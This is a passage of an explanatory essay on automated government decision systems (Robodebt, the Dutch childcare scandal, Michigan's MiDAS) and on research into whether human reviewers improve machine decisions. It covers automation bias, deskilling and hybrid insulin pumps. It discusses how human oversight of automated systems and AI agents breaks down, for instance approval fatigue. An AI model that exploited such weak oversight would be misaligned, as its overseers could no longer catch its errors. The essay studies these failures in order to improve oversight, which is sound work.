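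Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work. The scheme was therefore most likely to produce false debts for people who had taken the kind of work the law encouraged.

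A mismatch between two records can still be a good reason to investigate. According to a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the person and use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the department could treat the tax figure as correct without confirming it, and the person had to disprove it or face a debt and possibly a 10 percent penalty. The department pursued debts going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone might have needed payslips from a job they had left six years earlier.

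The scheme was also unlawful, and the government had early warning of this. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because it required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judgment approving the latest settlement, quotes this account from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023.

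Several people and bodies outside the automated process could have stopped it. An appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government carried on. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law.

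By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Federal Court of Australia noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to one of these debts.

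The government cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. It also paid about A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. Documents that came out through the Royal Commission supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average is about A$3,500 each after the A$35 million commission for the company that funded the lawsuit.

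Most claimants can choose either a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment, which may bring more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments are due in mid-2028.

The settlement compensates people for the averaging, not for receiving an automatic letter. It therefore does not pay people who answered the first letter and whose debt the department then calculated from income details they supplied.

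### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and later have to show what they paid. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a risk-classification model that the tax authority's benefits office used to help decide which applications to check. The model, introduced in 2013, learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave each new one a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

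One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, even though foreign parents living lawfully in the Netherlands could also be entitled to the benefit. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

A model like this can also reinforce its own errors. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants, and 5 percent of each group make mistakes. If officials check 100 of the Dutch files and 400 of the foreign ones, they will find about five mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. Unless the designers correct for the number of checks, the next version of the model will rate foreigners as four times as risky.

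The model only chose files for review, which makes it a decision-support system. But according to Amnesty, the reviewing official received no explanation of a high score. She could not tell whether it came from a suspicious invoice or from the applicant's nationality, so she could not disregard a score that had a bad basis. She did know the file had been scored as risky, which may have made an ordinary paperwork error look like fraud.

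Such an error could be ruinous because of how officials applied the repayment rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the office treated them as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

For example, a family with €10,000 in childcare costs and a benefit that covers 90 percent would receive €9,000 and have to pay the other €1,000 themselves. If the parents could prove only €9,600 of the payments, a proportional rule would give them 90 percent of that, or €8,640, and they would repay €360. Under the all-or-nothing rule they would repay the full €9,000. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which generally barred them from repaying in instalments.

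Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019. Many of these families therefore lost their entire benefit even though a human reviewer and human judges had considered their cases.

Officials also chose some of the victims without the model. An anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of wrongdoing, and the benefits office stopped payments to all of the agencies' customers as a group. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families in one such case. That year Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, wrote a memo saying that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers did not act on it. It is hard to say how many victims officials found through the model and how many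 through investigations like this one.

The scandal became public mainly through journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, a few members of parliament, and Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents. A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, officials, the courts and parliament, which had passed the strict law. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

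### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, looked for differences between the wages employers reported and the benefits unemployed people claimed. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it ran on "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of if-then rules.

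When MiDAS found a difference, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who used the agency's website had ten days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If a claimant did not answer in time, the rules required a finding that she had deliberately lied. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also said she had not meant to mislead anyone. MiDAS could not determine a claimant's intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

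The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. It had posted the questionnaire to her online account after she had stopped claiming, and she says she never saw it. If people did not pay, MiDAS began intercepting their tax refunds, and the agency could take money from their wages.

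Michigan also spread income over time. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended dividing earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better figures. A claimant who worked in January and was unemployed in March could then appear to have worked in March. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave averaging income over a quarter as the reason for 72 percent of reversals in a group of cases that agency staff had helped to decide. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice by then.

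The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after growing complaints. Critical audits and a federal lawsuit followed. The agency's first review covered 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December that 93 percent of the findings reviewed were wrong, and many later accounts repeat this figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the completed review, which covered more cases and found a slightly lower error rate.

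| | Decided by the computer | Flagged by the computer, then passed to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% (about 34,200) | 44% (about 9,900) |

The comparison can't show that investigators cut the error rate by about half, because nobody assigned the cases at random. The investigators may have received cases with more evidence. Suppose the review reversed 90 percent of findings against people who had never answered the questionnaire and 30 percent of findings against people who had. If 92 percent of the computer's cases and 23 percent of the investigators' cases were unanswered, the reversal rates would be 85 percent for the computer and 44 percent for the investigators, even if the investigators had not improved any decisions.

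A reversal also doesn't mean that the claimant was owed the money. In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In some others, the agency dropped the finding because the employer did not supply weekly wages, so the accusation was unproven rather than disproved. The agency also had an interest in the result because it was reviewing its own work, though it still reversed about 70 percent of the findings overall.

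The figures are much better evidence that involving an investigator was not enough to protect people. An agency that has to withdraw 44 percent of its fraud findings is failing badly. The court's account suggests a reason. Staff could make the findings themselves, but they applied the same logic trees, including the rule that silence meant fraud. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a person only rubber-stamps the machine's result. The problem in Michigan went further, because even a conscientious investigator who followed the rules would have reached the wrong answer.

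The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action ended in January 2024, when a state court approved a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency's supervisors did not have to pay anything in the federal case. An appeals court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

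### What a caseworker could have prevented

Michael Pitt, a lawyer for the Michigan claimants, blamed "the use of algorithms instead of people to adjudicate unemployment claims". One way to test this explanation is to imagine adding a caseworker to each system and changing nothing else.

In Australia, a caseworker who had to average incomes and treat a failure to reply as proof of a debt would have raised the same false debts, though more slowly. Needing an official for every debt would have made it harder for the department to pursue hundreds of thousands of people, but the woman in the example would still have received a bill for $5,850. A caseworker who could telephone her old employer and ask when she had left would have closed the case in minutes. The main thing the department removed was this kind of enquiry, and adding a person to approve each debt would not have restored it.

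Staff can also protect claimants by refusing to apply a rule they think is unfair. CSG advised the Michigan agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they considered it too harsh. Their reluctance may have let some real fraud through, but it would also have spared people who had made honest mistakes. Full automation removes this protection. CSG instead wanted an examiner to review each decision the software recommended. However, a manager would have had to approve any disagreement with the software, so agreeing would have been easiest for a busy examiner.

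The reversed burden of proof would have caused harm with or without a caseworker. In a hypothetical case, software flags 100 people, 20 of whom were overpaid, and half of both the overpaid and the others never reply. If the agency treats silence as proof, it raises 50 debts, 40 of them false. If it drops those cases instead, which takes a one-line change to the program, it avoids the 40 false debts but misses ten real ones, some of which it could recover by asking employers.

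Appeals should have caught many of the remaining errors, but few people in Michigan used them successfully. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7 percent, and the later review reversed most of the rest. The notices poorly explained why the agency suspected fraud and did not mention that people could appeal late for a good reason. Many learned of the accusation only after the 30-day appeal deadline. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015. Australian claimants could win their appeals, but each successful appeal cancelled one debt and left the averaging rule in place for everyone else.

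The Dutch case is the hardest of the three to blame on a lack of human involvement, though it used the most advanced software. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but it would not have helped a family that officials had already selected and that owed €9,000 over a shortfall of €400. A proportional repayment rule would have prevented much of the financial ruin even with a discriminatory model, though the discrimination would still have been a serious wrong.

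The reforms in Australia and Michigan address different parts of the problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to a review, plain-language explanations of the process, and published rules that outside experts could check. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions, a general halt to debt collection while a person disputes a debt, and a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings. It did not recommend that a person approve every automated decision.

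Michigan instead passed a law against fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. How much the law protects claimants depends on what investigators must do beyond confirming the discrepancy. Even when investigators had handled the cases, 22,589 in all, the agency later reversed 44 percent of the findings.

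## Whether a person in the loop improves the decision

Michigan's law is based on the assumption that an investigator will catch the computer's mistakes. Most decision-support systems depend on a similar assumption, and researchers have tested it on industrial operators, doctors, judges and online volunteers. People usually decide better with a machine's advice than without it. But when the machine decides better than they do, they tend to do worse with its advice than the machine would alone, probably because they can't tell which advice to reject.

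### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that human operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. In a chemical plant, operators usually watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around it. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She also takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get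 a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for this.

Monitoring an automated system is hard because even highly motivated people soon lose concentration when little happens. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

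Her argument about checking a computer's decisions applies most directly to decision support. If a company installs a computer because people's judgement is not good enough, its staff have no sound way to judge which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task", which may be too strong, because someone who is worse on average can still be better in particular cases. A caseworker may know, for example, that a wage record belongs to a different person with the same name. Whether the caseworker's review improves decisions depends on whether she can recognise the cases in which she knows better.

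### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish several ways reliable automation weakens a person's checks. Complacency means watching less closely because the machine has worked well so far. Automation bias goes further, because the person trusts the machine over other evidence. Either can lead to a loss of situation awareness, which leaves people unsure what the system is doing, as happened on the *Manawanui*.

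Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the effect of an imperfect aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students in a simple flight simulator watched a set of gauges, and some had a computer that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, these students responded to only 59 percent of the events, while students without the computer responded to 97 percent of the same events using the same gauges.

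Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated around 80 percent of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent.

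A good machine's errors are harder to spot because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewers missed a machine's errors at the same rates, they would still let through fewer errors from a more reliable machine. In 10,000 decisions, they would miss 350 errors from a machine that was wrong half the time and 30 from one that was wrong 1 percent of the time. But they would also catch fewer errors with the more reliable machine, and their job would be much duller.

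### What happens when the automation fails

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) supports the idea that more automation leads to worse performance when the automation fails. They pooled the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always went with better results, −1 if it always went with worse results, and 0 if there was no relation.

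| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off was sharpest in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to helping choose an action, with correlations of +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. This suggests that software that displays a patient's abnormal results leaves a doctor better prepared for its failure than software that recommends a treatment. But only two of these experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the result still needs to be confirmed.

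The correlations show how consistently performance got better or worse, but not by how much. Most participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but they believe complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results may not apply to a power station.

The trade-off may also be avoidable. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Wickens, who helped to write the meta-analysis, cites a 2010 finding by his team that more automation could improve routine performance without necessarily worsening the response to failures. He thinks such results may be explained by clear displays and by training that covers the automation's logic and teaches people to expect surprises. In one study of a remotely operated rover, sounds and visual cues about the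 automation improved operators' performance and reduced their loss of situation awareness.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Experiments on AI advice measure how good decisions are when everything works as designed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

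People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

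This average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments produced both results with the same kind of display, similar volunteers and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
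| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. The volunteers could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

Some arithmetic shows how well a reviewer has to judge. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *a* of them right. A reviewer overrides a share *r* of its correct decisions and a share *s* of its wrong ones. Together they are right in a share

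*a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s*

of cases. This is higher than *a* only if

*s / r > a / (1 − a)*

As an AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer must be much better at telling its wrong decisions from its correct ones to add anything. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, the reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. That ratio rises to 19 for an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, and to 99 for one that is right 99 percent of the time.

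The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a caseworker reviews only refused claims, and leaving a wrong refusal in place does ten times as much harm as wrongly approving a claim. If 95 percent of the software's refusals are correct, her reviews reduce harm as long as she is more than 1.9 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one. A reviewer can therefore reduce harm even while lowering overall accuracy.

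Results also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. For decisions between fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a *g* of −0.27. For tasks such as writing text or making images, they did slightly better, with a *g* of 0.19, but this came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The difference between tasks may be because people and AI can share creative work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned each of them separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether this works better.

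The analysis may make people look worse than they are, for two reasons. First, its baseline is whichever did better in each experiment, the person or the AI. Picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the baseline, and an agency has to choose before it knows which will do better. Second, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

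### Newer models and the chance to learn

That raised the possibility that better AI would eliminate the losses. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It draws on 420 papers, covers only generative AI and hardly overlaps with the earlier studies.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
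|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

The losses have persisted, but the new estimate is less reliable than one might expect from the number of papers. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, and because peer review takes time, the newest models are probably underrepresented.

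The update found better results where people and AI divided the work. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both results as hypotheses to test, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, interpret the 2024 data more hopefully. They found that the typical study was one session of about 30 cases, in which participants had no practice and never learned whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. When participants got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to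 do better (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero.

This makes sense, because people can't learn when to trust an adviser if they never find out when it was wrong. But none of the experiments tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Many workplaces, such as welfare offices, also lack this kind of feedback.

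*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reasonably asks why, legal and ethical reasons aside, a person should be involved at all if following the AI every time gives the best results. In welfare and sentencing, those reasons are a large part of the case for involving a person. The experiments mostly scored accuracy or quality and did not measure whether a claimant got a fair hearing.

### Judges and child-welfare staff

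Overrides are harder to study in courts, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem by studying bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the judges faced similar defendants but released different shares of them.

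In an invented example, one judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss their court date or commit an offence. Another judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 18 of them do. The ten extra releases add about four failures, which suggests that the defendants whom only the stricter judge would jail have a risk of about 40 percent. Angelova and colleagues used differences like this to estimate the results of each judge's overrides and compare them with the algorithm's.

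About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

The study measured misconduct before trial, and a judge may have other reasons for a decision, such as the effect of jail on a defendant's children. Even so, it is strong evidence against assuming that discretion improves predictions. It also shows that a few people can improve on the algorithm. A court could identify them only by tracking the results of overrides, which courts don't normally do.

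People did better in a case where the software was clearly wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

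The staff could hear what the caller reported and look up the family's records themselves, so they had evidence that did not depend on the score. The Dutch officials were given a risk score without an explanation of what lay behind it. The judges also had evidence of their own, but mostly used it badly. Extra evidence gives people the chance to correct a machine, but they also need to know how much weight to give that evidence.

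### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

Even if advice improves decisions today, people who rely on it might become less able to decide without it. Some of the best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1 percent of patients with the software and 46.6 percent without it.

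To see how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The Hospitalist. A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the Polish figures as HMP Global Learning Network reports them.

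| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI, before exposure | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Odds of detection, after compared with before | 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

If the patients before and after were alike, the Polish decline means that doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients in every 1,000. But the decline could have causes other than lost skill. The AI researcher Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the software on, the detection rate was only about 25 percent, lower than before the software was introduced. A heavier workload or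 a change in the patients could explain that more easily than lost skill alone.

The Norwegian trial found no loss, but it can't rule one out. For the six experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio went as low as 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so their growing experience may have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Both studies also fit an effect that depends on how doctors use the software. The Polish centres used it for some examinations and not others, so doctors there may have grown used to its help and been less careful without it, while the doctors in Norway knew they no longer had it.

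Learning with computer-aided detection software may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with the software later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study had only six endoscopists, so individual talent could account for much of the difference.

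### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks a rule requiring human oversight can do harm even when an agency obeys it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. He objects first that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, for the reasons the experiments show, and second that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. A government that could not defend letting software decide who goes to jail can adopt the same software if a judge signs each decision, and can then blame the judge when the system causes harm.

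The Wisconsin court's ruling on COMPAS fits this pattern, because the court allowed use of the secret score partly because judges were free to depart from it. Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

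One reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue this about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Agents are software that carries out many steps by itself, and they may ask for so many approvals that the user stops reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept that using agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. But they want developers to build interfaces that help people follow what an agent is doing, and employers to train staff, rotate them and preserve their skills. They also warn that poor oversight may be self-reinforcing, because companies often use people's feedback to train later models.

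The Allegheny County case supports this reply, since staff there corrected a faulty system. But good review is expensive, and agencies often buy software to save money on staff. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right even if his pessimism about reviewers goes too far. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight but does not specify what share of errors a person must catch. An agency could measure the share its reviewers catch by adding cases with known errors to their work. If they caught 20 out of 100, nobody could reasonably present them as the main safeguard.

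Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, arguing that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. In a control room, an operator who distrusts a working controller might switch it off. Distrust matters less in file review, provided the planted errors are rare and never reach a claimant.

### Designs that help

One way to keep people from simply adopting an AI's answer is to have them record their own first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think, such as having them wait for the advice or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a busy office might soon drop them.

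Judging first can also make people cling to their own mistakes. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The design raised both *s* and *r* in the formula. It therefore best suits tasks that people do about as well as the machine, and it could make results worse where the machine is much better. Deciding twice also takes longer. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

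Telling people how confident the AI is takes almost no effort, but it had no significant effect on average in the 2024 meta-analysis. It can help only if people act on the confidence figures and the figures are accurate, meaning that decisions marked 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. Berger and colleagues' results suggest pairing this information with feedback on past cases.

Sending only some cases to people has the best evidence from practice. Two radiologists normally read each breast X-ray in Swedish screening. In the MASAI trial, whose results on cancer detection appeared in 2025, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this standard reading or to a version in which AI sorted the X-rays. In the AI group, one radiologist read most X-rays, two read those with the highest risk scores, and the software marked suspicious areas.

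| | Standard reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Number of readings | About 110,000 | About 61,000 |

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the sorting and how much from the marks. A radiologist still saw every X-ray. Where people see only the cases software selects, as in the English project on falls, checking a random sample of the others would show how many the software wrongly leaves out.

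An official who reviews 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do only 45. To check every case properly, an agency would need nearly seven times as many reviewers. It could instead send reviewers only 15 percent of the cases, which would cost no more than the hurried review of everything, but this works only if the software can pick out the doubtful cases.

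Giving reviewers the authority to overrule the system is easier. Asking them for a short reason whether they agree or disagree would avoid the incentive to agree that the consultants' plan in Michigan would have created. There is less direct evidence for this design than for the others, although staff in Allegheny County sometimes overrode a score even when they needed permission.

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator where this is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training should teach general strategies instead of responses to particular faults.

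When a machine improves results, practising without it on real cases makes those results worse. If the Danish figures held elsewhere, turning off the software for one colonoscopy in ten would leave adenomas undetected in about 12 more patients in every 1,000. Practising on recorded examinations with known results would avoid this, and doctors would also learn straight away what they had missed.

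## Insulin pumps, driverless taxis, trading and software agents

Some systems don't fit the rule that machines should control fast physical processes while people make social and economic decisions. Insulin pumps control a physical process, but many still depend on the user to report every meal. Driverless taxis steer themselves and request human help when something unusual blocks the road. Trading programs make economic decisions in thousandths of a second, and software agents do office work where a mistake might misname a file or delete a database.

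### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose, a sugar, from the blood. Too little insulin raises their blood glucose, which damages organs over the years, and too much can lower it enough to make them lose consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system uses a feedback loop to keep glucose between these extremes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, usually every five minutes. A program compares the reading with a target and adjusts the insulin that a pump delivers through a thin tube.

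An insulin pump can't remove insulin it has already given. Insulin also acts slowly. The review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* puts the delay in absorbing it at 30 to 100 minutes.

In an invented example, a woman's glucose is 12 millimoles per litre and her target is 6. Each unit of insulin eventually lowers her glucose by 2, so she needs three units. Five minutes after the pump delivers them, her glucose is still about 12. A controller that used only the latest reading would give her three more units. If it repeated this every five minutes, she would have had 36 units after an hour, a potentially fatal dose. Real controllers avoid this by estimating how much insulin has yet to act and subtracting it from the next dose.

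Meals are harder to handle because food can raise glucose faster than the pump's insulin can lower it. The sensor's readings also lag behind blood glucose because it measures glucose in the fluid under the skin. *The 'Designer' Artificial Pancreas* identifies the slow action of insulin as the main limit on most fully automated systems. Giving more insulin when glucose rises quickly would help, but the extra insulin would still be working after the body had absorbed the meal, and glucose might then fall too low.

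A user who reports a meal before eating gives the controller information that no sensor has yet. Most commercial systems are therefore hybrids. The user enters the amount of carbohydrate at each meal and typically confirms a dose, while the pump adjusts her insulin automatically between meals and overnight.

This division of work can fail if she reports the meal late. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that the pump will already have responded to the rising glucose, and that some dose calculators don't count this extra insulin. Suppose her meal needs six units, and the pump has given 2.5 before she enters the meal. If the calculator then adds the full six, she gets 2.5 units too many, enough to lower her glucose by a further 5 mmol/l. The review advises people to reduce a late dose or skip it.

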